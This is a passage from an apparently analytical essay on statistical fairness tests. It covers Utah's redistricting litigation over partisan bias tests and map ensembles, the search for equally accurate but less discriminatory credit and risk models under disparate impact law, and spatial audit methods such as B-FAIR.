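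A map with a Democratic seat can pass both tests, for example with Democratic shares of 51, 36, 30 and 23 percent. But the mapmaker would have to divide the Democrats outside the city in this uneven way, and if they are scattered fairly evenly, there may be no sensible way to do it. Political scientists call this problem the "Utah paradox", and the legislature's own experts acknowledged it in court.

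### The legislature's case

Senator Brady Brammer, the bill's sponsor, defended the tests as "objective measures" of whether a map is unduly partisan, according to Deseret News (2025). Proposition 4 mentions measures of partisan symmetry but doesn't specify which ones to use. Gibson had written in August that, given this general language, "the legislature retains discretion" to determine the best methods. The Utah State Legislature's *Legislative Defendants' Brief in Support of 2025 Congressional Plan* (2025) relied on that passage. Brammer argued that Gibson had "invited" lawmakers to clarify the law, according to the Daily Herald's *Anti-gerrymandering plaintiffs allege lawmakers have violated the Utah Constitution again*. The Utah Senate's *Proposed Redistricting Standards Bill Now Include Three Tests* adds that Democrats had proposed the ensemble analysis.

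A good argument for fixed tests is that mapmakers know in advance what the law requires, and judges can't choose a measure after seeing which party it helps. A number in a statute also supplies the standard that Chief Justice Roberts found missing in *Rucho*.

The partisan bias test also has serious academic support. Jonathan Katz, a political scientist at Caltech who testified for the legislature, considers it the only valid measure of partisan symmetry. If fairness means symmetry, a small party isn't entitled to a seat. Most neutral maps fail the test, but that isn't a decisive objection to it. Neutral maps of Pennsylvania are asymmetrical too, and many people would see that as a reason to depart from them.

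But in Pennsylvania either party can win a statewide majority, so symmetry there protects voters in actual elections. In Utah, improving Democrats' prospects in a tied election that nobody expects usually means giving up the one seat they could win. Katz and his co-authors had themselves written that the promise of symmetry "seems empty" to a minority party in such a state. Katz also testified that he would not judge a map by one or two rigid cut-offs. Sean Trende, the elections analyst who drew the legislature's map, had told lawmakers that the partisan bias test was much more useful for chambers with many districts, but they applied it only to Congress. Christopher Warshaw, the plaintiffs' expert, said their own legislative districts would have failed it.

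### Map C and the rival ensembles

The legislature adopted Map C, which divides Salt Lake County between an eastern and a western district. The plaintiffs, who included the League of Women Voters, offered Map 1 and Map 2 as alternatives. Map 2 revised Map C to split fewer cities and divide Utah County once instead of twice. The scores below come from Gibson's *Ruling and Order* (2025). Jowei Chen, who had also testified in Pennsylvania, built the ensemble for the plaintiffs.

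| | Map C | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan bias test | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Mean–median difference (limit 2 points) | 1.45 | 5.82 | 2.38 |
| Deviation from Chen's ensemble (limit 95%) | Above 99.99% of maps | Pass | Fail |
| Republican share in the least Republican district | 56.1% | About 43% | About 47% |

None of the three maps passed all three tests on Chen's ensemble. Map C's result depended on which ensemble was used, and the experts' ensembles were very different. The next table, calculated from the counts in Gibson's ruling, adds one of Trende's ensembles and an older one from ALARM, a redistricting research project with ties to Harvard.

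| Ensemble | Maps with a Democratic district | Share of those passing the partisan bias test | Share of all-Republican maps passing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, 10,000 maps | 99.93% | 0.05% | 6 of 7 maps |
| Trende, 100,000 maps | 60% | 11% | 86% |
| ALARM, about 6,000 maps | 45% | 5% | 93% |

In every ensemble, all-Republican maps were far more likely to pass, so discarding the maps that fail removes most of those with a Democratic seat. But an all-Republican map was an extreme outlier in Chen's ensemble and quite ordinary in the other two.

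The neutral rules explain most of the difference. Chen's maps had exactly equal populations and three county divisions each, the fewest possible. Trende's software ignored the boundaries of several counties, including Salt Lake County. His maps most often had eight county divisions, and nearly half contained a district in disconnected pieces. The ALARM maps followed the criteria that the legislature had substituted for Proposition 4. A third expert for the legislature, Michael Barber, programmed his software to keep every county whole except Salt Lake County. About 98% of his 50,000 maps divided that county among three or four districts, though its population requires only two. Roughly half of his maps had no Democratic district.

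Barber objected that Chen's maps kept producing a district in northern Salt Lake County. Chen replied that two cities in the south of the county straddle the border with Utah County, so an algorithm that avoids splitting cities and counties will tend to join southern Salt Lake County to Utah County. Trende thought Chen's maps were "too compact for what real people were thinking". His objection would matter if the comparison were with typical human mapmakers, but Proposition 4 requires compactness "to the greatest extent practicable".

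Gibson found only Chen's ensemble reliable. Chen's algorithm is proprietary, although he gave it to the other experts and they didn't challenge it. Trende's own maps provide more convincing evidence. When Chen kept only the ones with four or fewer county divisions, Map C fell outside the middle 95% of those maps, the range Trende had used to approve it.

### Gibson's ruling and what followed

In November 2025 Gibson blocked Senate Bill 1011 because it probably violated the right of Utah's voters to reform their government by initiative. She denied that her August remark about discretion had invited the bill. The remark, she wrote, had explained why Proposition 4 left the legislature's powers intact, and discretion to choose the best methods didn't include choosing ones that defeat the law's purpose. Her best evidence was that only 11 of Chen's 10,000 maps passed the partisan bias test. Proposition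 4 requires maps that follow its ranked criteria, so a test that nearly all such maps fail can't enforce it.

She also found that Map C itself violated Proposition 4. It split three cities into 11 pieces, while each of the plaintiffs' maps split one city into two. Trende had drawn Map C with precinct-level election results on his screen, although Proposition 4 forbids lawmakers to consider such data while drawing. One of the redistricting committee's chairs had criticised a member of the public's earlier map for the same reason.

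Gibson's reliance on the efficiency gap is less persuasive. Warshaw calculated a gap of 11.7% in favour of Republicans for Map C, but leaving out a single Senate race raised the figure to about 18%. In a state with four districts, moving one seat from one party to the other changes the score by 25 points.

Gibson ordered the state to use Map 1, and a federal court later left it in place, according to the League of Women Voters' *VICTORY*. The litigation continues. In January, Gibson (2026) noted that other claims were still pending in her court, and KSL's *Utah Supreme Court justice who signed Proposition 4 repeal petition will stay* describes a redistricting case before the state's highest court. After this November's election, Roth (2026), in *How Utah's redistricting fight may have backfired on Democrats*, suggested that the dispute may have spared Republicans a bigger loss. That is plausible,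 since Ohio's map backfired on Republicans in the same election.

### Keeping the best of many neutral maps

A better statistic would have fixed the Utah paradox, but not the more general problem that a mapmaker who knows the test can choose a map with it in mind.

Both sides in Utah chose which maps to put forward. Trende gave the legislature at least ten maps, all of which passed the partisan bias test, and the committee's chairs published five. The maps they left out included one with a district in northern Salt Lake County. Lawmakers also changed the tests after publishing the maps. The 3 October draft of the Utah State Legislature's *S.B. 1011* required a map to fall between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the ensemble, but the version they passed three days later used the ranked marginal deviation instead. The plaintiffs took Map 1 from Chen's 10,000 maps and made minor adjustments.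 Its least Republican district is about 43% Republican, near the Democratic end of the range that covers 95% of the ensemble (42.6% to 45.5%). This choice could hardly affect the number of Democratic seats, but it could make the one Democratic seat safer.

The advantage from selection is easy to calculate. Suppose a party draws N independent maps under perfectly neutral rules and keeps the one it likes best. If we place the maps on a scale from 0 to 1 according to how they rank in the reference distribution, the N draws divide the scale into N + 1 gaps of equal average length. The best map therefore lies on average at

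N/(N + 1).

With 16 draws, the party's best map falls on average at the 94th percentile, which passes a 95% cut-off. The best of 16 will exceed the cut-off about 56% of the time, but the party can then use its next-best map. With 1,000 draws, about 50 will exceed it, and the best of the rest will typically be within a tenth of a percentile point of the limit. A computer can do this in minutes. The bias comes entirely from choosing among the maps, so no single map in the sample shows any sign of bias in how it was drawn.

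The party's gain depends on how widely neutral maps vary. In the 2018 North Carolina ensemble, with the 2012 votes, a cut-off of 5% in each tail would have allowed five to eight Democratic seats out of 13. In Alabama, Republicans won every seat in 24.2% of the neutral maps that Ford and Spiwak kept, so ten draws would include at least one such map 94% of the time. In Utah, the party would gain little if the sample had to follow Chen's rules, because only seven of his maps had no Democratic district.

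### Searching with short bursts

Simple sampling is a slow way to find rare maps. Short-burst optimisation is faster, and needs only a neutral Markov chain and a score to maximise:

1. Start from any valid map and run the chain for a small number of steps, such as ten.
2. Find the best-scoring map that the chain visited in that burst.
3. Start the next burst from that map, and repeat.

The chain moves at random within a burst, so it can pass through worse maps on the way to better ones, and each new burst starts from the best map found so far. Suppose, to simplify, that a party wants three improvements and that each takes about 100 bursts to find. The search would then take about 300 bursts. A neutral sampler that had to produce all three improvements at once, each with an independent chance of one in 100, would need about a million draws.

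Kenny and colleagues used this method to estimate how far each party could gerrymander after *Callais*. A more cautious party could instruct the program to reject any map that fails a published test and maximise the party's seats among the rest. The final map would pass every published test, however extreme the search that produced it.

The same kind of search can find fairer maps. *The Promise of Computational Redistricting* describes how Amunson, Becker and colleagues used an optimising algorithm for voters who challenged Wisconsin's legislative maps. They treated some criteria, such as equal population, as fixed limits and had the program improve others, including compactness and partisan balance. Republican legislators saw that the resulting map would undo their advantage, so they enacted the Democratic governor's map instead. Amunson and colleagues were lawyers and consultants for one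 side, and they admit that no algorithm can produce a single neutral map.

### How much choice the legal criteria leave

Perhaps strict enough criteria would leave a party few maps to choose from. This year, in *Redistricting Without Tradeoffs*, Stephanopoulos used more than 14 billion computer-generated maps to test whether such criteria conflict. The maps cover Congress in all 44 states with at least two districts, and both legislative chambers in seven of those states. In most states, the correlation between any two criteria was close to zero. A mapmaker could usually make districts more compact, for example, without splitting more counties or treating the parties less fairly.

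The criteria do eventually conflict on the Pareto frontier, the set of maps that can't improve on one criterion without getting worse on another. Stephanopoulos found that even there, a small sacrifice on one criterion usually buys a large gain on another, and that most enacted maps are far from the frontier. He suggests that courts overestimate conflicts because they think about adjusting a particular map. When an algorithm began altering a court-drawn map, improving one criterion tended to worsen others. Once it had moved far enough from that map, it found many maps that were better all round.

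Stephanopoulos draws the encouraging conclusion that a state adopting a biased map can seldom blame compactness or county lines. But if fair maps are usually as compact as unfair ones, an unfair map can look just as respectable. He even suggests that states accused of racial gerrymandering could filter his maps for ones that achieve their racial goals without sacrificing other criteria. A party could filter maps in the same way to gain seats.

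A rough calculation shows how much choice mapmakers might still have. Suppose the law requires a map to be in the best 10% on each of six unrelated criteria. One map in a million qualifies, so a sample of a billion contains about 1,000 qualifying maps. If the partisan result is also unrelated to the criteria, the qualifying map that most favors a given party is, on average, better for that party than 99.9% of all the maps in the sample.

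Real criteria are related to some degree, and Stephanopoulos mostly reports correlations between pairs of them. Utah is also a clear exception. Even in Trende's ensembles, maps with fewer split counties and more compact districts were more likely to contain a Democratic seat. Because Utah has only four districts and one large cluster of Democrats, a strict reading of Proposition 4 nearly determines the result. Strict criteria can therefore limit a mapmaker, but only in states with suitable geography.

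### Possible remedies and their costs

One response is to use several statistics, as Barber recommended in his report for the legislature. This works best when the statistics fail for different reasons. Utah's mean–median test added little to the partisan bias test because both are unreliable when one party dominates. More tests also produce more false alarms. If five independent tests each flag 5% of neutral maps, about 23% of neutral maps will fail at least one. A court can avoid this by weighing the results together, but it then regains the discretion that fixed tests are supposed to remove. A search program can also find a map that passes five published tests almost as easily as one that passes a single test.

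Keeping the test secret, or choosing it after the map is final, makes this kind of search harder. Proposition 4 does something similar by requiring the "best available" methods without naming them. But then a legislature acting in good faith can't be sure its map is lawful, and a judge or an expert can favour the measure that gives the answer they want. A compromise would be to publish the neutral rules and a long list of statistics and past elections, then draw a few by lot once the map is final. A mapmaker could still aim to do well across the whole list, but would have to leave a safety margin. Future elections are the only test nobody can prepare for exactly, but the results arrive after voters have already used the map.

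Selecting the final map at random, as in the commission that Rodden and Weighill imagined, removes the party's choice. The main drawback is that the result then depends entirely on the neutral rules and, as in Pennsylvania, on where each party's voters live. A random draw from Chen's ensemble would almost certainly have given Utah a Democratic district, while a draw from Trende's would have had a 40% chance of giving it none. Officials would also be unable to respond when residents point out that a line divides their neighbourhood, unless they could edit the map after the draw, which would bring back some of the opportunity for manipulation.

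A state could allow a limited choice instead. If the legislature picks from three random maps, its favourite will be at the 75th percentile on average, well short of what it could get from 1,000. If each party strikes out one map, and they rank the maps in opposite orders, the middle map survives. That map is at the 50th percentile on average and is less likely to be extreme than a single random draw. Under either procedure, the state would need to commit publicly to the software, the rules and the source of randomness before anyone sees a map. Otherwise officials could keep drawing until they get a set they like.

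## Credit and hiring models: searching equally accurate alternatives

A bank that trains a model to predict who will repay a loan could have trained many others that make about as many mistakes. With those models, the bank would often refuse different people, and with some it might refuse far fewer women or Black applicants. Under a long-standing rule in American discrimination law, a practice that falls more heavily on one group may be unlawful if another practice would serve the same purpose with less disparity. When the practice is a predictive model, a computer can search for such an alternative.

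### Why equally good models disagree

No model can perfectly predict who will repay a loan or do well in a job. As Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, two models can make the same number of errors about different people. Small choices, such as which records the developer keeps and which random numbers start the training, affect which people a model gets wrong.

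The Rashomon set contains all the models that predict about as well as a chosen reference model. Its name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Let err(f) be the share of cases that model f gets wrong, f₀ the reference model (usually the most accurate one available) and ε the extra error we are willing to tolerate. The set then consists of every model f in some class with

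err(f) ≤ err(f₀) + ε.

When these models give the same person different predictions, researchers call it predictive multiplicity.

Suppose a lender has had 1,000 past applicants, half from group A and half from group B. It knows whether each applicant had a long credit history and whether they had paid their rent regularly. For simplicity, suppose it also knows which applicants would have repaid a loan.

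| Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long history and regular rent | 270 | 30 | 200 | 100 |
| Long history only | 104 | 96 | 160 | 40 |
| Regular rent only | 98 | 102 | 40 | 160 |
| Neither | 60 | 240 | 100 | 200 |

The lender can approve or refuse each row, which gives 16 possible rules. Twelve of them refuse the top row or approve the bottom one, and each makes at least 464 errors. The other four make nearly the same number of errors as one another.

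| Rule | Errors | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require a long history | 284 | 72% | 28% | 44 points |
| Require either | 288 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Require both | 292 | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Require regular rent | 296 | 48% | 52% | 4 points |

If ε is below 0.4 percentage points, only the long-history rule is in the set, and the lender can defend its 44-point gap as necessary for accuracy. If ε is 0.5 points, the rule requiring either also qualifies, so the lender could have cut the gap to 20 points. At 1.5 points, all four rules qualify and the gap could nearly disappear. The data don't determine which tolerance is right. Someone has to decide whether one percentage point, or ten more mistakes per 1,000 applicants, is a lot.

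The choice of statistic matters here too. Group B's approval rate is 60% if the lender requires either and 20% if it requires both, but the gap between the groups is 20 points in each case.

### Three steps of a disparate impact claim

A practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but produces worse results for a protected group, such as women or a racial minority. The claim does not require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court developed the idea in employment cases, beginning with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote the burdens of proof into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe the three steps:

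1. The claimant shows that the practice leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group, usually with a statistic such as the gap above.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves an important and legitimate business goal.
3. The claimant shows that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same goal with a smaller disparity and without undue hardship.

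A claimant who can't complete the last step loses. That step also depends on ε, because the alternative has to perform comparably well and the law doesn't give a number for "comparably".

*Callais*, the 2026 voting rights decision, has a similar structure, since a challenger's map must also achieve the state's aims. But in a Title VII case the court examines whether the employer's aim is good enough, while under *Callais* a state may count partisan advantage among its aims.

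### The law in late 2026

Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact liability. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told them to eliminate it as far as possible, as the National Apartment Association's *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations* explains. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July, reversed a credit rule that dated from 1977. The new text says that the credit discrimination statute "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the consumer advocacy group NCLC. A lender is still liable if it deliberately uses a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for race.

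Other agencies have moved the same way. In January the federal housing department proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations (HUD, 2026), and in August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026). The Justice Department argues that hiring procedures are "presumptively job-related", which would make it much easier for employers to justify them. Former equal-employment officials replied that the department relied heavily on an opinion signed by only one justice, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also planned to withdraw its guidelines on how employers can justify a selection test, with final action projected for November, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

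Agencies can't repeal statutes, though, and private claims remain possible. Title VII still contains the three steps. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, so mortgage applicants can rely on it whatever HUD does. But someone refused a car loan would have to use state law or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The CFPB rule may not survive, because the National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn it, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed another suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

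### A typical model can still fail

An enacted map passes an outlier test if it is typical of neutral maps. A disparate impact claim depends on whether a better alternative exists, which is a much harder test for the defendant to pass. In the lending example, the four rules within 1.5 points of the best have gaps of 44, 20, 20 and 4. A lender that requires both a long history and regular rent is in the middle of that distribution, so it would pass an outlier test. It could still lose a disparate impact case because it could have required only regular rent.

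For the same reason, picking a model at random is a poor way to be fair. A random choice among the four rules gives an average gap of 22 points, more than five times the smallest one. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) cites earlier research showing that a random member of a Rashomon set may be significantly more discriminatory than the best one. Drawing an electoral map at random at least stops the mapmaker from choosing one for party advantage, whereas a lender who draws a rule at random gives up the chance to choose the one with the smallest gap.

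The existence test has the technical advantage of needing no weights. If we added a thousand near-copies of the long-history rule, 44 points would become the typical gap, but the lender could still require regular rent payments instead. However, the limits of the set matter more, because a single extra model can decide a disparate impact case, whereas adding one map to an ensemble of 50,000 barely changes it.

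Searching for a less discriminatory model also requires data on each past applicant's group, even if the model itself never receives it. After *Callais*, challengers to an electoral map can't use race to draw their example map. If courts applied the same idea to lending, they would exclude most methods of finding such a model.

### Listing, sampling and searching

A computer can list the whole Rashomon set for some simple kinds of model. The TreeFARMS algorithm does this for small decision trees, which reach a prediction through a short series of yes-or-no questions. More complex models have too many variants to list, so analysts usually train a sample of models with different settings and data.

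Frohnapfel and colleagues compared the two methods on three datasets. One came from COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. TreeFARMS found more than two million trees for the COMPAS data, and they did not all make the same prediction for 52.0% of the people in it. For a sample of just 500 trained trees, the figure was 48.0%.

The sampled models have to differ in their training data as well as their settings. Frohnapfel and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which coin tosses decided the outcomes of half the cases, so good models ought to disagree about them. Yet 10,000 trees trained on identical records agreed about many of these cases. Training only 200 trees, each on a different random resample of the records, revealed most of the disagreement. But the best tree was right 78.2% of the time, and the experiment counted any tree within ten percentage points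 of that as comparable, a loss of accuracy that a lender would rarely accept.

The list counts every tree once, but training produces some trees much more often than others, so a sample of trained trees follows a distribution that nobody chose. Mathematicians at Duke University warned about the same problem with electoral maps.

A small random sample can show that models disagree about many people and still miss the least discriminatory model. If one model in 100,000 has a gap small enough for a claimant's case, 500 random draws have a 0.5% chance of including it. Searching directly for models with small gaps is more efficient, much like using short bursts to find maps that favour a party.

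### A search in Catalonia's prisons

Singh and Castillo tried such a search on RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to rate people's risk of reoffending. They translated the legal definition of recidivism into an algorithm and used it to label 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019. They trained their models on the earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 from 2019.

The models are simple scorecards that add up whole-number points. An optimisation program first searched for the most accurate scorecard, then for others whose accuracy was within a set tolerance of the first and whose error rates differed as little as possible between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Neither search ran long enough to prove that its result was the best possible. At a tolerance of one percentage point, ten runs produced 78 models in total.

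The scorecards gave quite different weights to the same facts, but two chosen at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most disagreements were about people near the cut-off. The COMPAS trees disagreed more, perhaps because Singh and Castillo also required their scorecards to have small error gaps and scores that never rise with rehabilitation, which left fewer models to choose from.

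The 78 models sometimes disagree, so a prison still has to decide which one to use. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 assigns. The table gives results for 2019 unless marked otherwise. CatBoost is a more complex method that an outside audit had recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi. The false-positive gap is the largest difference between groups in the share of non-reoffenders predicted to reoffend.

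| | RisCanvi | CatBoost | Most accurate scorecard | Lowest of 78 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.7% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| Reoffenders missed | 84.3% | 12.1% | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| False-positive gap in training data | 4.9 points | 17.8 | 30.1 | 14.2 |
| False-positive gap in 2019 | 7.5 points | 11.4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

### When the answer depends on the model

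One model may refuse a borrower whom an equally accurate model would approve, and the lender then can't say that accuracy required the refusal. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for this situation.

Frohnapfel and colleagues measure the problem with a conflict ratio, the share of models in the set that disagree with the majority about a person. It runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. In the lending example with all four rules, the 400 applicants who have only a long history or only regular rent each score 0.5. The EU's AI Act calls for information about how accurately high-risk systems perform for "specific persons", and Frohnapfel and colleagues think conflict ratios could help provide it. They recommend human oversight for people with high ratios.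 In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) warn that agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because all the models may make the same mistake.

The lowest-score policy resolves the conflict in the individual's favour. Compared with the most accurate scorecard, it reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as risks from 43.0% to 27.8%, but missed nearly twice as many reoffenders. Singh and Castillo defend this on the principle that doubt should benefit the accused. A lender that approved every applicant accepted by at least one model would also be more generous, but it would have to pay for the extra defaults.

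Haghighat and colleagues try to remove the conflict by correcting the models. Their program finds pairs of models that disagree about similar people and adjusts the predictions of whichever model does worse on records neither has seen. This often brought disagreement close to zero with little loss of accuracy. Another of their techniques is more troubling because it can treat a training case as an outlier and reverse its label if nearly all the good models get it badly wrong. In lending, this would record some people who repaid, contrary to the models' predictions, as having defaulted. If those people came mostly from one group, the models would agree more because the program had erased evidence in that group's favour.

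### Showing that an alternative exists without building it

A rejected job applicant usually can't train a rival to the employer's model, and the employer may refuse to share its data and model, claiming they are trade secrets. Cen and colleagues propose an easier form of proof. They estimate the Pareto frontier, here the lowest prediction loss that a model of a given size could achieve at each level of disparity. If the employer's model is well above the frontier, a better one should exist.

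They derived a formula for how an upper bound on the frontier shifts as models and datasets grow. A claimant can train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to the results and extrapolate to the size of the disputed model. This requires test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the employer's model and its training set. A judge could more easily order an employer to disclose this information than the model itself.

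The formula covers only one measure of disparity, the difference between groups' rates of favourable predictions, and it depends on assumptions about how the data were generated. It still worked in simulations that violated those assumptions, but the experiments used synthetic data. A court would want to see the method predict the frontier for a real hiring model before relying on an extrapolation from seven small models.

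### Who chooses the class of models

The developer decides which models count as alternatives, partly through the data it collects. If the lender in the example had never asked about rent, it could only approve or refuse people by credit history. Requiring a long history would then be the only rule with close to the best accuracy, and the 44-point gap would look unavoidable. Frohnapfel and colleagues accept that their results hold only for the class of models an analyst has chosen.

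The choice of which class of alternatives to search is less of a problem for claimants, because the law lets them propose any practice that serves the employer's or lender's goal. For example, they can propose collecting rent records if that would not cause undue hardship. One suitable alternative from any class is enough to prove their point. The choice is more of a problem when a company searches its own models and reports that it found nothing better, because a failed search within one class proves little about alternatives outside it.

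### Gains that disappear on new people

A search may find a model whose errors balance between groups only by chance in one dataset. Suppose 1,000 models all have the same true gap in approval rates between two groups, with both rates near 50%, and we test each model on a fresh sample of 200 people per group. Chance typically moves each measured gap by about five points, so the best-looking model will appear roughly 16 points better than it is. The effect is usually smaller when all the models are tested on the same people, because much of the sampling error is then common to all of them.

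In the Catalan training data, the search and the lowest-score policy together cut the false-positive gap from 30.1 points to 14.2. In 2019 the most accurate scorecard already had a gap of only 2.5 points, and the reduction to 0.5 was smaller than the typical variation between runs. The gap for missed reoffenders stayed at 5.9 points. Both scorecard methods had smaller gaps than RisCanvi, but most of that improvement came from retraining on better data rather than from searching for fairness.

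The remedy is to choose the alternative using data from one group of people and measure its advantage on another. Courts should require this of both sides, because a lender can also search for a dataset on which its own model looks fair.

### Accuracy is an objective too

A Rashomon set requires a stated objective, which sampling maps was supposed to avoid. Without a measure of success, nobody can say which models are equally good. About 71% of the people released in 2019 did not reoffend, so a model that predicted nobody would reoffend would be right 71% of the time. This is how RisCanvi can be 71.5% accurate while missing most reoffenders. By accuracy, it beats the most accurate scorecard and CatBoost by about seven points or more, so neither would count as comparable. By balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for reoffenders and non-reoffenders, RisCanvi is about 15 points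 behind both.

Considering profit can also change the answer. Suppose the lender earns $1,000 from each loan that a borrower repays and loses $5,000 on each default. Requiring both conditions would earn $120,000 on the 1,000 applicants. Requiring only a long history, the most accurate rule, would lose $256,000, and the other two rules would lose even more. The lender therefore couldn't reduce the gap below 20 points without losing money.

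Disparate impact law makes the defendant state and justify its goal, so the judge doesn't have to invent one. That works only if the court examines the justification. If hiring procedures are presumed to be job-related, an employer could pick the measure of success that makes its model look hardest to replace, much as a state can now add aims until no other map meets them all. Requiring companies to record their measure of success and their tolerance before they train a model would make this harder, though a company could still run private trials first.

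## Decisions across neighbourhoods: auditing against a simulated fair system

Many automated decisions depend partly on where people live. Car insurers, for example, charge more in areas with more thefts and accidents. If people from ethnic minorities are more likely to live in those areas, an insurer can charge them more without holding any data on ethnicity. Citizens Advice's *Discriminatory pricing* reported that people of colour in Britain may be paying £250 a year more for car insurance than white people.

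*Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, then examined 6.1 million policies for the Financial Conduct Authority, the industry's regulator. In Luton, where 43% of residents are from minority ethnic backgrounds, adjusting for expected claims, age and other factors reduced the gap from almost £300 to £28, on an average premium of £627. So whether the insurers look fair depends mostly on whether expected claims are a legitimate reason to charge more. The insurers calculated those expected claims themselves, so they supplied part of the standard used to judge them.

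An auditor in this position usually can't train alternative models, as a claimant in a lending case might, but can simulate other decisions that a fair system could have made about the same people. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, November 2026) gives a protocol for such audits. The protocol compares the actual decisions with a "fair world", a declared model of how outcomes would vary if the system were fair.

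### Two declarations and three computations

The protocol has six steps:

1. Declare who is comparable (a value judgement). The regulator, with experts and the people affected, chooses which features may legitimately influence the decision.
2. Declare the fair world (a value judgement). The regulator decides how much outcomes may vary from place to place for legitimate reasons.
3. Model the geography (a computation). The auditor estimates where the protected group lives and how the features in step 1 vary by location, without using the decisions.
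4. Measure the disparity between comparable people, along with its uncertainty (a computation).
5. Calibrate the result by simulating fair decisions about the same population (a computation).
6. Report the verdict together with the declarations behind it.

Jafta and colleagues argue firmly that in step 1 the auditor should subtract the part of a feature that location explains, and their simulations assume that this adjustment is right. Suppose incomes average £40,000 in one district and £25,000 in another. Someone earning £45,000 in the first then counts as comparable to someone earning £30,000 in the second, because each earns £5,000 more than the local average. This prevents the advantages of a rich district from counting as personal merit, but a lender could reasonably reply that the person on £45,000 can afford a larger loan. Jafta and colleagues accept that location is a proper basis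 for pricing flood insurance, and they want regulators who reject the adjustment to say so at this step.

### The B-FAIR measure

The protocol measures disparity with a statistic called B-FAIR. Let πᵢ be the protected share at person i's location, meaning the estimated probability that somebody living there belongs to the protected group. The auditor links each person to the 20 others with the most similar adjusted features and gives each linked pair a weight

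wᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² ÷ 2h²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between their features and h is the median distance among linked pairs. A perfect match has a weight of 1, and a pair at the median distance about 0.61. Let Δᵢⱼ be 1 if the person living where the protected share is higher got the bad outcome and the other did not, and 0 otherwise. The disparity is

T = Σ wᵢⱼ |πᵢ − πⱼ| Δᵢⱼ ÷ Σ wᵢⱼ,

with both sums taken over all linked pairs.

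For example, take three pairs of loan applicants with weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.4. In the first pair, the lender refused the applicant from an area with a protected share of 70% and approved the one from an area with 20%, so the pair adds its weight times the difference in shares, or 1 × 0.5. In the second, the lender refused only the applicant from the area with the lower share, and in the third it refused both, so neither pair adds anything. Dividing 0.5 by the total weight of 2 gives a T of 0.25.

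*Spatial Fairness* (2024) criticises earlier measures for considering only location and ignoring legally protected characteristics. B-FAIR connects the two, but through neighbourhoods rather than individuals. If a lender refuses a Black applicant and approves an otherwise identical white neighbour, the pair adds nothing to T because the protected share is the same for both.

Since the protected shares and adjusted features are estimates, the auditor computes T for 1,000 plausible versions of them and uses roughly the fifth percentile as the system's score. A system therefore scores highly only if its disparity is large compared with the uncertainty.

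### Simulating fair decisions

Even a fair system is expected to produce some disparity on this measure. If two comparable people each have a 50% chance of refusal, there is a one-in-four chance that the lender refuses the one from the area with the higher protected share and approves the other. To find the expected disparity under a fair system, we replace Δᵢⱼ in the formula with pᵢ(1 − pⱼ), where pᵢ is person i's probability of a bad outcome under that system and i is the person from the area with the higher share. The result differs from city to city because it depends on where people live and which of them are comparable.

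To estimate it, the auditor fits a model to the actual decisions:

log(pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ)) = a + b·fᵢ + Sᵣ(sᵢ).

Here fᵢ stands for the person's adjusted features and sᵢ for their location. Sᵣ is a smooth surface, built from bumps centred on an r × r grid, that raises or lowers everyone's chances in an area. The model leaves out the protected group and its geography. With r = 2, the bumps are at the corners of the city and can represent only broad gradients. With r = 3, they are half the city's width apart, and with r = 6, a fifth of the width.

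The auditor then uses the fitted probabilities to simulate 499 complete sets of decisions, keeping everyone's home and features fixed, and computes the score for each. These scores are the reference distribution. The auditor flags the system if 24 or fewer of them are at least as high as the real score, which sets the threshold at (24 + 1) ÷ 500, or 5%.

If the fitted probabilities were exactly right, a fair system's real decisions would be another draw from the same distribution and would rank in the top 25 of the 500 at most 5% of the time. But the probabilities are fitted to the decisions being tested, so the 5% limit is approximate, and an unfair system's decisions affect the benchmark used to judge it.

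### How flexible the fair world should be

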